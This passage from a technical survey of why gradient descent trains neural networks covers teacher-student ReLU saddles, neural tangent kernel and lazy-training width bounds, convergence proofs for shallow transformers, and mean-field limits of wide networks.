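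The question goes back to Yuandong Tian's 2017 paper *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*. Tian considered two students with different directions in the teacher plane and showed that they cannot form a critical point if both lie between the teacher vectors or both lie outside. Even this result relied on an inequality he had checked only numerically. Li and colleagues attribute to him the conjecture that the loss has no spurious minima. They prove it for angles up to 90 degrees without using that inequality.

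### From the list to convergence

The loss never rises along gradient flow, which keeps the weights bounded. A Łojasiewicz-type inequality, which is weaker than the PL inequality, then shows that the path has finite length and so converges to a point. If both student vectors are nonzero at that point, it is on the list of critical points. In that case, the gradient-flow version of the avoidance theorem rules out the saddles for almost every starting point, leaving only the two global minima, where either w₁ = v₁ and w₂ = v₂, or w₁ = v₂ and w₂ = v₁.

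The hard part is showing that a student vector almost never shrinks to zero, where the loss is not differentiable. Li and colleagues slowed down time in proportion to the length of the shrinking vector. The slowed flow expands volume near almost all the end points, so only a set of starts with zero volume can stay close to them. Two end points needed a separate calculation because, at each of them, one student vector already matches its teacher neuron while the other shrinks to zero pointing exactly away from the remaining teacher neuron.

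The resulting theorem holds for initial weights of any size, but gives no convergence time.

### First phase: both students line up

When the initial weights are small, both students turn to the bisector before they grow much. The teacher's pull on a student's direction has a fixed strength, while the other student's influence is proportional to its own length and so is negligible at first. The teacher's pull always has a component towards the bisector, unless the student points exactly along it or exactly opposite. The students turn quickly while they are short because turning speed is inversely proportional to length.

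The two student neurons then grow along the bisector, where their total length ℓ obeys dℓ/dt = s − ℓ and the difference between their lengths stays constant. If the teacher neurons are at a right angle, ℓ approaches 1.51 and gets 95% of the way there in three units of time. If both student neurons started short, each reaches a length of about 0.76. At this point, which is one of the bisector saddles, the loss is 0.089, 87% below its initial value, even though neither student neuron is closer to one teacher neuron than to the other.

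### Second phase: the split

At the saddle, the student makes its most useful errors on inputs nearly perpendicular to the bisector. Let z be the input's component along the bisector and u its component along the splitting direction. When z is close to zero, exactly one teacher neuron is active and the teacher's output is about sin(α/2)|u|, while the student's is almost zero. Now move the two students apart by ε each, in opposite directions along the splitting direction. Their joint output changes only on inputs with (s/2)|z| < ε|u|, where it rises by ε|u| − (s/2)|z|. These are inputs on which it was too low. Averaging over the Gaussian inputs shows that the loss falls by ρε², up to terms of order ε³, where

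ρ = 4 sin(α/2)/(πs).

Under gradient flow, the gap between the students therefore grows like e^(ρt). At a right angle, ρ is about 0.60, so the gap doubles every 1.2 units of time. Separating the students perpendicular to the teacher plane also lowers the loss, but only half as much, because the output no longer changes most where the error is largest. Those gaps grow at a rate of 0.30. These two rates match the magnitudes of the negative eigenvalues of the Hessian that Li and colleagues computed.

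Many analyses of feature learning simplify the loss in a way that removes this second phase. The squared loss equals a constant, minus the correlation between the student and teacher outputs, plus half the mean square of the student's output. The last term is tiny when the weights are small, so these analyses drop it and keep the rest, called the correlation loss. This loss is a sum of terms of the same form, one for each student neuron. Li and colleagues proved that, among vectors of a fixed length, only the one along the bisector minimises each term. All the student neurons therefore turn toward the bisector, however many there are, and no term in the loss pushes them apart.

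For a right angle, suppose the two students turn away from the bisector at their saddle length, each moving sideways by ε. The sideways movement lowers the correlation loss by 0.60ε², but turning at fixed length also reduces each student's component along the bisector, which raises the correlation loss by ε². The full loss includes the missing term, the one for the student's own output. At the saddle, this term cancels the ε² increase because the total length there is already optimal, so only the 0.60ε² improvement remains.

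### Why the escape time grows like log d

A random vector in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along any given direction. The initial gap a₀ along the splitting direction is therefore about r₀/√d, where r₀ is the average initial length of the students. While the students grow along the bisector, the gap grows in proportion to their length raised to the power ρ, so it is roughly a₀/r₀^ρ when they reach the saddle. From there it grows exponentially, and it takes a time of about

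(1/ρ) log(r₀^ρ/a₀)

to reach a fixed small size. Li and colleagues proved this formula for the time since the start of training, up to an error that does not depend on d. If each initial weight is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then r₀ is about σ√d and the time becomes

(1/ρ − 1) log(1/σ) + ½ log d.

So going from 100 inputs to 10,000 adds only about 2.3 units of time. Li and colleagues tested the formula on random starts with σ = 10⁻⁴ and found slopes against log d between 0.48 and 0.55, close to the predicted ½. The time from the split to the global minimum hardly depended on d.

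The proof of this rate assumes that the two students start with comparable lengths, positive components along the bisector, and components of opposite sign along the splitting direction. At most one Gaussian start in eight has the right signs. The rate may hold without the sign conditions, since the experiments used ordinary random starts and the difference between the students is what grows at the saddle. The initial weights must also be very small, with r₀√d well below 1, because the students' initial gap across the d − 2 directions outside the teacher plane is about √d times as large as a₀. The split inside the plane grows twice as fast as this gap but needs time to overtake it. No one has yet proved a bound on the escape time that holds with high probability from a random start.

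### How far the result reaches

These results are for gradient flow on the population loss, so they don't establish how many training examples are needed or which step sizes work. They also require the teacher's two output weights to be equal. This leaves only a quadratic signal in the splitting direction, which makes the teacher a target of leap 2. If the output weights were unequal, a linear signal would reveal that direction.

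The restriction to two neurons matters most, because the proof requires a loss without spurious minima. Such minima exist for the three-neuron teacher of Zimmermann and colleagues and for the teachers with 6 to 20 neurons at right angles in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. With those teachers, gradient descent could avoid every saddle and still converge to a spurious minimum.

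## Wide networks whose weights barely move

Spurious minima don't matter if training never gets near them. When a network is very wide relative to the size of its training set, almost every random starting point has weights with zero training loss nearby, and gradient descent reaches them before any neuron has moved far. A proof therefore only has to cover the loss in a small region around the starting point.

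### The kernel and the lazy regime

The gradient ∇f(x) of a network's output with respect to its weights describes how the output on input x responds to a small change in each weight. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs is the inner product of their gradients,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on an input x′ changes the network's output on an input x. For n training examples, its values on all pairs form an n × n matrix. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) and proved that, in deep networks with smooth activations, it stays constant over any finite training time in the limit where every hidden layer is infinitely wide.

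If the gradients keep the values they had at the initial weights θ₀, the network equals its linearisation,

f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The linearised network is usually nonlinear in x, but it is linear in the weights, so its squared loss is convex in them. Any network behaves like its linearisation for the first few steps. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy if the paths of the network and its linearisation stay close until training stops. A lazy network is in effect a kernel method, a linear predictor built on features fixed in advance.

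### Why the training errors decay

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, gave the standard proof for two-layer ReLU networks with m neurons and a factor 1/√m in front of the sum over neurons. The output weights are randomly 1 or −1 and stay fixed. The hidden weights start as independent standard Gaussians and follow gradient flow on the squared loss, summed over n training inputs of length 1. Let r be the vector of errors, with rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. By the chain rule,

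dr/dt = −H(t)r,

where H is the tangent kernel matrix for the hidden weights. Its entry for examples i and k is xᵢ·xₖ times the share of neurons that are active on both inputs. The equation is exact at any width, and the difficulty is that H changes as the neurons move.

Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of H. The squared length of r falls at the rate 2rᵀHr, which is at least 2λ‖r‖². This amounts to a PL inequality with μ = λ, so the loss decays exponentially as long as λ stays above a fixed positive number.

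At the start of training, the neurons are random and independent, so H is close to its expected value H∞ when the network is wide. Du and colleagues proved that the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of H∞ is positive if no two inputs are parallel. As a neuron's weight vector w varies, the gradient for input xᵢ jumps where w is perpendicular to xᵢ. The gradients for the other inputs do not jump there, so no weighted sum of the gradients can cancel for every w. If the width is of order n²/λ₀², up to a logarithmic factor, λ starts above ¾λ₀ with high probability.

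During training, H changes only when a neuron switches on or off for some input. A neuron whose weights move by at most R can switch for xᵢ only if its initial value of w·xᵢ lies between −R and R. That initial value is a standard Gaussian, so it falls in this range with probability below 0.8R. If R is a small enough multiple of λ₀/n², too few neurons switch to bring λ down to ½λ₀.

**How far neurons move.** The factor 1/√m limits the speed of each neuron to √(n/m)‖r‖. If the errors decay like e^(−λ₀t/2), no neuron moves more than 2√(n/m)‖r(0)‖/λ₀ in total. In a wider network, each neuron has to move less because more neurons contribute to the change in the output.

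The argument looks circular, because the errors decay only if H is stable, and H is stable only if the neurons move little, which in turn relies on the decay. To break the circle, suppose that some neuron is the first to reach distance R. Up to that moment λ has stayed above ½λ₀, so the errors have decayed and no neuron has moved further than the bound above. If that bound is smaller than R, this is a contradiction, so no neuron ever gets that far. Since ‖r(0)‖ is of order √n, the condition works out as a width of order n⁶/λ₀⁴. The result is that, with high probability over the initial weights,

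‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ₀t)‖r(0)‖² for all t.

Du and colleagues extended this to gradient descent with steps of order λ₀/n², and to gradient flow on both layers. The labels only have to be bounded and can be noise, so the theorem gives no guarantee about new inputs. In an experiment with 1,000 random inputs and random labels, wider networks fitted the data faster, fewer neurons switched, and the largest distance any neuron moved was smaller. The widths tested were far below 1,000⁶ = 10¹⁸.

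### Two inputs at an angle

For two unit inputs at an angle θ, H∞ has ½ on the diagonal, because a random neuron is active on a given input half the time. The off-diagonal entry is

cos θ (π − θ)/2π,

with θ in radians. The eigenvalues are ½ plus this entry, which governs the sum of the two errors, and ½ minus it, which governs their difference.

When the two inputs are 90 degrees apart, both eigenvalues are 0.5. At 10 degrees, they are about 0.965 and 0.035, so the difference between the errors on the two inputs shrinks about 14 times more slowly than at 90 degrees. At 10 degrees, 5.6% of random neurons are active on exactly one of the two inputs, so a step that raises the output on one raises it almost as much on the other.

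Whether this matters depends on the labels. Suppose a very wide network starts with output zero. At 10 degrees, reducing the errors a hundredfold takes 4.8 units of time if the two labels are equal, but 132 if they are opposite. At 90 degrees it takes 9.2 in both cases. The theorem has to cover the worst labels, so its rate depends on the smallest eigenvalue, λ₀. The width it requires contains the factor 1/λ₀⁴, which makes it about 42,000 times larger at 10 degrees than at 90.

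Adding examples to a training set can lower λ₀ but never raise it, and λ₀ is never larger than the smallest eigenvalue for any pair of inputs in the set. *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) points out that Du and colleagues overlooked this dependence on n, so the width they require grows even faster than n⁶.

### How much width the proofs need

Later proofs lowered the required width considerably. *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues, 2022) creates the neurons in pairs with identical hidden weights and opposite output weights, so the network's output is exactly zero at the start. Earlier proofs kept the initial output small with a factor of 1/√m, and dropping that factor allows a different step size and a tighter analysis.

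For classification with the logistic loss, the required width depends on the margin γ by which the kernel's features separate the two classes. Ji and Telgarsky showed in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (2019) that if γ stays fixed, the width needs to grow only logarithmically with n.

| Proof for two-layer ReLU networks | Loss | Sufficient width, up to constants |
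|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | squared | n⁶/λ₀⁴ |
| Song and Yang (2019) | squared | n⁴/λ₀⁴ |
| Munteanu and colleagues | squared | n²/λ₀² |
| Ji and Telgarsky | logistic | (log n)/γ⁸ |
| Munteanu and colleagues | logistic | (log n)/γ² |

For the squared loss, Munteanu and colleagues note that worst-case inputs require at least about n neurons, since the network has to memorise n labels. Other results set conditions on the number of parameters instead. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved convergence when the number of parameters exceeds n². For deep networks, *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) shows that the initial kernel is well conditioned when the last two hidden layers have about n weights between them, which is possible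 with as few as √n neurons.

The constants in these width requirements also matter. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for two-layer tanh networks, with every step verified by the proof checker Lean, and calculates the widths it requires. For 16 random inputs in 8 dimensions, the theorem requires between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons. For 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, it requires at least 10¹⁶. A few hundred million neurons are enough to bring the initial kernel close to its expected value, and the proof requires the rest to keep it close during training. Zhu concedes that the result has little practical relevance. The theorem shows that these widths are sufficient, and nothing suggests that they are necessary.

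### Laziness comes from the scale of the output

Chizat and colleagues showed that lazy training comes from the scale of the output relative to the weights, and that width is only one way to produce it. If a small change in the weights changes the output a lot, the network can fit its labels before its gradients have changed much.

The two-weight network from the first section shows this at a fixed width. Scaling its output by α makes it compute αab. It starts at a = 1 and b = 0, where the output is zero, and the label is again 1. When α = 1, gradient flow ends at about (1.27, 0.79), while the linearised network ends at (1, 1). The kernel, a² + b², more than doubles during training. When α = 100, the network and its linearisation both end within 0.0001 of (1, 0.01), and the kernel grows by 0.02%.

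For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues derived a general criterion by comparing how much one small step changes the loss with how much it changes the gradients of the output. Training is lazy if

κ = (initial error) × ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖²

is much smaller than 1, where Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at the start. Multiplying the output by α divides κ by α, provided the initial error stays bounded. In the two-weight example κ is exactly 1/α. They also proved that if the initial output is zero, then over a fixed training time the weights move a distance of order 1/α, and the outputs of the network and its linearisation differ by an amount of the same order.

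The effect of width depends on the factor in front of the sum over neurons. Du and colleagues use the factor 1/√m, which makes κ shrink like 1/√m, so wide networks become lazy. With the factor 1/m, the bound on κ no longer goes to zero as m grows, and the neurons keep moving at any width. Large initial weights also make a ReLU network lazy, because doubling all the weights of a two-layer network quadruples its output.

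Chizat and colleagues tested the effect by training ReLU networks to match a teacher network with three neurons and 100 inputs. With 50 neurons in the trained network and 1,000 training examples, the test loss rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the linearised network's test loss. When they instead increased the width m, the test loss became high if the output was scaled by 1/√m but stayed close to zero if it was scaled by 1/m.

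### Transformers near their starting weights

Attention complicates the proof because every softmax weight depends on all the tokens. *On the Convergence of Encoder-only Shallow Transformers* (Wu, Chrysos and colleagues, 2023) analyses a model with one softmax attention layer, a ReLU, an average over positions and a linear output. Let F be the matrix whose rows are the last hidden layer's outputs on the n training examples. The gradient with respect to the output weights alone is Fᵀr, so a PL inequality holds with μ equal to the smallest eigenvalue of FFᵀ. Wu and colleagues showed that this eigenvalue is bounded away from zero at initialisation and stays large enough during training for the training loss to decay exponentially to zero. They assume that the tokens within each input are linearly independent and that different inputs are sufficiently dissimilar.

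The abstract of their paper gives a width of order n², but that figure is for attention scores divided by k. With the usual division by √k, their theorem requires a width of order n³, up to logarithmic factors. Dividing by k makes the scores tend to zero as the width grows, so in the limit the softmax gives every token the same weight and attention only averages the tokens. In a test on images of handwritten digits, a transformer with this scaling and a width of 16,384 trained extremely slowly.

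The proof does not require the kernel to stay constant. In the experiments with the usual scaling, the kernel changed rapidly at the start of training on synthetic data and settled later, and the attention patterns on the digit images changed a lot.

*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a full feedforward layer and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The convergence rate depends on the smallest singular value of the attention layer's output. If attention just averages the tokens, every position gets the same output, so this singular value is zero and the bound guarantees no progress. A residual connection adds the original tokens back and makes the singular value positive again. The theorem assumes a suitable starting point, and the paper leaves open which random initialisations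 provide one.

Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers*, avoid the smallest eigenvalue altogether. Their transformer has m attention heads, each followed by one neuron with a smooth bounded activation such as tanh, and sums the results with the factor 1/√m. After each step of gradient descent, they project the weights back to within a distance of order 1/√m of their starting values for each head. After τ steps, the training loss at the average of the weights visited is, with high probability and up to constants, at most

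D²/√τ + √(D log(n/δ)/m) + √(D³/m).

Here D is the token dimension plus a term logarithmic in m, and δ is part of the allowed probability of failure. The three terms have separate causes:

- The first is the optimisation error, which shrinks with more steps.
- The second is the approximation error of representing the target with m random heads. The bound must hold at all n examples at once, which costs only a factor of log n.
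- The third is the linearisation error, the difference between the transformer and its linearisation near the start.

The width required by the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of training examples, n, and does not depend on sequence length. Sequence length could enter the bound only through the gradient for the attention weights, which contains the softmax-weighted covariance matrix of the tokens. If every token vector has norm at most 1, the trace of this matrix is at most 1 for any number of tokens. In recurrent networks, the corresponding gradient is a sum over all time steps and can grow exponentially with sequence length. The transformer avoids this growth but needs more memory, because it has to keep the whole sequence.

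The step from n³ to log n depends on a much stronger assumption about the labels. Wu and colleagues' result covers labels that follow no rule, and fitting such labels takes a number of parameters that grows with n. Arda and colleagues assume that the labels come from a function that an infinitely wide lazy transformer can represent with a limited change to each head. For other targets, the bound gains a term for the distance to the nearest such function. The bound also levels off above zero when the width is fixed.

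Du and colleagues prove that the weights stay near their start, whereas Arda and colleagues use projection to keep them there. They suggest that weight decay or early stopping could have a similar effect in practice. They also trained a transformer without projection on a task where each value depends on the value L steps earlier. As L grew, the transformer's gradients remained stable and its validation loss hardly changed, while a recurrent network got worse.

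### The price of fixed features

The main objection to this theory is that lazy networks learn no features. Each hidden neuron keeps almost exactly its initial random direction, so training only finds a good combination of the features present at the start. The two ReLU neurons in the previous section turned towards the teacher's neurons, which a lazy network's neurons cannot do. This limitation can provably reduce accuracy. *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK* (Li, Ma and Zhang, 2020) gives targets that gradient descent learns more accurately than any kernel method can with polynomially many samples.

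Chizat and colleagues measured the gap on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared widened versions of two standard convolutional networks with the same networks made lazy by multiplying their outputs by 10⁷.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
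| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The difference in test accuracy is 28 points for VGG-11 and 34 for ResNet, but fixed features do not account for all of it. The lazy networks could not fit their training data, because their kernels had some very small eigenvalues and the corresponding errors hardly shrank. Chizat and colleagues cite a linearised network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%, and a random-features method that reached 84.2%. Methods with fixed features can therefore do much better than the lazy VGG-11 and ResNet, though none of them matched the standard networks.

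Standard random initialisation makes networks lazy if all their layers become wide enough. Chizat and colleagues accept this, but argue that networks that perform well in practice are far from that limit.

Defenders of the theory dispute parts of this picture. St-Arnaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proves that the activations of the last hidden layer change during training, contrary to a common description of the lazy regime. These changes are not necessarily useful. Simon and colleagues defend the theory more modestly, counting kernel regression among the solvable settings that give intuition about learning, as the harmonic oscillator does in physics.

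The theory also predicts training speed better than its worst-case bounds suggest. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, found that real labels mostly have small components along the kernel's slow directions, which are the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. On CIFAR-10, the squared component of the labels along an eigenvector is roughly proportional to the square of its eigenvalue, except for the few largest eigenvalues. They proved the same relation for two nearby inputs, where the smallest eigenvalue is proportional to the angle between the inputs. The difference between the labels is also proportional to this angle if similar inputs have similar labels.

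The training errors follow a similar pattern, with the squared component along each eigenvector proportional to its eigenvalue. Marreddy and Liu assumed this and derived a formula for the loss that uses all the eigenvalues. It closely matches the training curve of a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, whereas the bound based on the smallest eigenvalue is almost flat. The formula still treats the kernel as fixed, and they acknowledge that it cannot describe feature learning or the unstable behaviour that large step sizes produce.

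## Infinitely many neurons: the mean-field limit

Even an infinitely wide network can learn features if the sum over neurons is scaled by 1/m instead of 1/√m. Gradient flow on such a network provably converges to a global minimum if it converges at all and certain other conditions hold. This theorem gives neither a convergence rate nor a sufficient width, and most later work tries to find them.

### A network as a distribution over neurons

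Let θⱼ stand for all the weights of neuron j and φ(x; θⱼ) for its output, such as cⱼReLU(wⱼ·x). The network computes

f(x) = (1/m)[φ(x; θ₁) + … + φ(x; θₘ)].

The network's output is an average over its neurons, so it depends only on how they are distributed over the space of possible weights. In the mean-field limit, any probability distribution ρ over neurons defines a network, whose output is the average of φ(x; θ) over ρ. The gradient for each neuron also contains the factor 1/m, so the step size is multiplied by m to keep neurons moving at the same speed at every width.

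| | Lazy scaling | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the sum | 1/√m | 1/m |
| Distance each neuron moves as m grows | shrinks to zero | stays of order 1 |
| Tangent kernel during training | constant in the limit | changes |
| Description of the limit | a linear model with fixed features | a moving distribution over neurons |

In principle, a network loses little accuracy by having finitely many neurons. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved under mild conditions that the lowest loss achievable with m neurons exceeds that of the best distribution by at most a constant divided by m. This is because the average output of m neurons drawn at random from the best distribution has variance of order 1/m.

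### Convex, but not easy

If a fraction s of the neurons comes from one distribution and the rest from another, the network's output is s times the output of the first distribution plus 1 − s times the output of the second. The squared loss is convex in the output, so it is also convex in the distribution. Gradually replacing the neurons of any non-optimal network with neurons from an optimal one would therefore lower the loss.

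Gradient descent can only move neurons continuously, though, not replace them. Mei and colleagues compare the neurons to a gas. If the neurons occupy two separate regions of weight space, the share in each region stays the same as long as the regions remain apart.

A small example shows the consequences. Let x be a single Gaussian input and ReLU(x) the target. Each neuron has one weight u and outputs u²ReLU(x) if u is positive and u²ReLU(−x) if u is negative. Let A be the sum of u² over the positive neurons divided by m, and B the same for the negative ones. Then

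loss = ¼(1 − A)² + ¼B²

dA/dt = 2A(1 − A)

dB/dt = −2B².

B shrinks to zero from any starting value, and A tends to 1 from any positive value. If every u starts at 1 or −1 and one neuron in a million is positive, A still reaches ½ after 6.9 units of time. But if all neurons start negative, none changes sign, because a neuron's speed is proportional to |u|. A then stays at zero and the loss never falls below ¼, even though replacing a few neurons with positive ones would lower it immediately.

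### The theorem of Chizat and Bach

Several groups derived the mean-field limit independently in 2018. Mei and colleagues, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden in *Neural Networks as Interacting Particle Systems*, and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* mainly studied how closely stochastic gradient descent follows the limit. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, studied where training ends up in the limit. Their theorem has four main premises.

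1. The loss is a convex function of the network's output, as the squared and logistic losses are.
2. Neurons are homogeneous. In the main version, doubling all the weights of a neuron quadruples its output, as for a ReLU neuron with an output weight. A second version covers bounded activations such as the sigmoid, where the output only has to be proportional to the output weight.
3. The initial distribution covers all directions. More precisely, every continuous path from some small sphere around the origin to some larger one must meet the support of the distribution. A uniform distribution on a sphere in between satisfies this, but no finite set of neurons does (with two or more weights per neuron).
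4. The flow converges to some limiting distribution. Chizat and Bach assume this. They consider non-convergence unlikely but could not rule it out under useful conditions.

A further technical condition excludes pathological functions. Under these conditions, the limiting distribution is a global minimum. The loss of finite networks also tends to the minimum as width and training time go to infinity, with the limits taken in either order.

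The theorem does not apply to ReLU networks with the usual parameters, because the gradient of a ReLU neuron's output jumps where its hidden weights are zero. Chizat and Bach cover the same class of functions by giving each neuron a fixed random sign and replacing each weight v with v|v|.

Mei and colleagues give an example where the second premise fails. The task is to distinguish two Gaussian distributions with the same mean and different variances. The network has 800 neurons without output weights, and its activation function first falls and then rises. The initial weights are Gaussian, so they cover all directions. Training reached a low loss from one initial scale but a high loss from another. The limiting equation predicted both outcomes, so adding neurons would not have helped.

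### Why a bad limit is unstable

The proof uses a function that Chizat and Bach obtain by differentiating the loss with respect to the distribution. For the squared loss, it is

g(θ) = average over the data of (f(x) − y)φ(x; θ).

The function g(θ) is the rate at which the loss changes when one adds a small amount of neuron θ to the network. Each neuron moves down the slope of g, and g changes as the network does. Because the loss is convex in the distribution, the network is at a global minimum exactly when g is zero at every neuron present and not negative anywhere else. Stationarity is much weaker, since it only requires the slope of g to be zero at the neurons present.

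Suppose the flow converges to a distribution that is not optimal. At this limit, g is negative in some directions. Consider the set of directions where g is below a level −η, chosen slightly below zero. At the edge of this set, the slope of g pushes neurons inwards, so once the flow is close to its limit, neurons inside cannot leave. By homogeneity, a neuron of length r in a direction where g equals −η lengthens at the rate 2ηr. The neurons in the set therefore grow exponentially and carry the network away from the supposed limit, which is a contradiction.

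The argument works only if some neurons lie in the set. The third premise ensures this, because a continuous flow cannot open a gap in a distribution that surrounds the origin. Chizat and Bach prove that the covering property holds at every finite time, although it can fail in the limit.

The theorem gives no rate because the set may contain very few neurons. In experiments, modest widths were enough. With a four-neuron ReLU teacher, a student with 5 neurons failed, but students with 10 and 100 neurons succeeded. Chizat and Bach also compared this method with spreading fixed neurons over the whole weight space and training only the output weights. That problem is convex, but it needs a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the dimension.

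### How wide a real network must be

A finite network starts as a random sample from the initial distribution, and the sampling error can grow during training. With D weights per neuron and small enough steps, Mei and colleagues bound the difference in loss up to time T by roughly

e^(CT)√(D/m),

where C is a constant. If C is 1, training for 20 units of time instead of 5 makes the bound about 3 million times larger, and compensating for that takes about 10¹³ times as many neurons. The bound is useful when training is short. In the task with two Gaussians and a monotone activation function, the time needed does not grow with the input dimension d, so a width and a number of samples proportional to d are enough.

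Many targets take much longer to learn. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, studied targets that depend on one hidden direction and have information exponent k of at least 4, meaning that the first useful signal about the direction has degree k. Gradient flow then takes a time of order d^(k/2), for which the exponential bound would require an impractically large width. They proved that a width polynomial in d suffices, with an exponent proportional to k. In these problems, the rate at which a neuron amplifies errors is at most a constant times its speed, so errors grow little during the long initial period when neurons hardly move. Their general theorem also requires that the loss be strongly convex for a neuron close to a teacher neuron, and that disturbing one neuron have little effect on the others on average.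 They do not believe all their conditions are necessary.

Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, removed the time limit under a different condition. They follow the deviation between each neuron and its counterpart in the infinite network. Sampling keeps adding deviations of order 1/√m, and the interaction between neurons damps them. They grow only where a neuron sits in a non-convex part of its landscape. The growth rate there is an average of the network's errors times second derivatives of the activation function, so it is at most a constant times √L, where L is the loss of the infinite network above its minimum. Total growth is then at most

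exp(C ∫ √L dt).

If L falls faster than 1/t², the integral is finite even for infinite training time. If the integral is also at most of order log d, training reaches any given loss with a polynomial number of neurons, training examples and gradient steps.

No general theorem guarantees that L falls this fast. In the one-input example, neurons of the wrong sign shrink slowly, so L approaches 1/(16t²), which just misses the condition. Glasgow and Bruna's simulations often satisfied the condition when the target was a smooth distribution over neurons.

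### Training with noise

Adding Gaussian noise to every gradient step, along with weight decay, removes the need for homogeneity and for a special initial distribution. Physicists call such noisy motion Langevin dynamics. In the mean-field limit, the flow then lowers

loss + (λ/2)(average of ‖θ‖²) − (entropy of ρ)/β,

where λ is the strength of the weight decay and a larger β means less noise. The entropy term rewards spread-out distributions and makes the whole expression strictly convex. Because noise pushes neurons in every direction, no region of weight space stays empty. For bounded, smooth neurons, Mei and colleagues proved that the flow converges to the unique minimum from any start where this expression is finite.

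Training to an accurate solution can take a long time. Apart from the effect of weight decay, the loss at this minimum can exceed the best possible loss by an amount of order D/β, so an accurate solution may require β to grow with D. The noise is then weak, and a neuron in a poor valley stays there until a rare run of kicks carries it over the barrier. Mei and colleagues' proof suggests a training time exponential in D in general, though some problems need only constant time. Their width bound is in turn exponential in the training time.

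Later work shows that the finite network stays close to its mean-field limit at all times if a logarithmic Sobolev inequality holds. This condition is the analogue of the PL inequality for noisy training, and it gives exponential convergence. However, Glasgow and Bruna point out that it often just replaces the need for exponential width with a need for exponential running time.

### Infinitely deep and wide transformers

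*Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) extends the mean-field limit to attention. Each layer averages the outputs of its attention heads, so a distribution over head parameters describes the layer. Residual connections make each layer a small change to the tokens, and with infinitely many layers the tokens change continuously with depth. The model has no feedforward layers, fixes the key matrix, and adds a bias to the query.

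The convergence theorem concerns N training examples. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue, integrated over depth, of the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the value matrices. If λ₀ is positive at the start and the initial loss is below

Cλ₀³/N³,

gradient flow converges to a global minimum and the loss decays at least as fast as e^(−Cλ₀t/N), where C depends on the size of the initial weights. Despite the mean-field description, the proof works as in the lazy regime: the loss decays before the weights have moved far enough to halve λ₀.

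Barboni and colleagues proved that the kernel is nondegenerate for almost every finite set of randomly drawn tokens, regardless of how many tokens there are. The condition on the initial loss is much harder to meet. They suggest starting with all value matrices at zero, which makes the transformer return its input unchanged. With the squared loss, the targets must then lie very close to the input tokens, and doubling the number of examples reduces the permitted initial loss at least eightfold.

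### Why spurious minima survive

The three-neuron teacher of Zimmermann and colleagues produces a spurious minimum at every finite width. This does not contradict the theorem, because no finite student satisfies the third premise. At that minimum, g is negative in some directions. Neurons in those directions could grow and move the student away from the minimum, but a finite student may have none there, which the third premise rules out.

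In the one-input example, training fails only if all m neurons start with the wrong sign. With random signs, the probability of this is 2⁻ᵐ, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten neurons. More generally, if the premises of Chizat and Bach's theorem hold and the student can match a fixed teacher, the theorem implies that the probability of ending above any given positive loss tends to zero as the width grows. Mei and colleagues say that they do not prove that finite networks have a unique local minimum.

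The theorem applies when the teacher stays fixed while the student grows. It doesn't cover students that grow along with their teachers, as in Safran and Shamir's experiments, where the two were the same size and failures became more common as both grew. Huang and colleagues make the related criticism that infinite-width results offer little guidance on how wide a network has to be for a particular target.

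## General convergence theorems and proofs of failure

Two recent theorems about networks in general seem to contradict each other, but they make different assumptions about the activation function and about whether the network is large enough to fit its training data exactly. In June 2026 Wang proved that, from almost every starting point, gradient descent on a broad class of networks gets close to a stationary point, and that all stationary points outside a set of zero volume are global minima. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, proved that stochastic gradient descent on large ReLU networks fails to reach the global minimum with probability close to one.

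### A PL inequality almost everywhere

Let r be the vector of all errors on n training examples with d outputs each, and let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the single outputs. The gradient of the average loss is Jᵀr/n, so

‖∇L‖² = rᵀJJᵀr/n² ≥ (2μ/n)L,

where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, the tangent kernel matrix at the current weights. This is a PL inequality whose constant changes during training. Proofs in the lazy regime keep μ above a fixed positive number, whereas Wang proves only that it is never exactly zero, which allows the weights to move much further.

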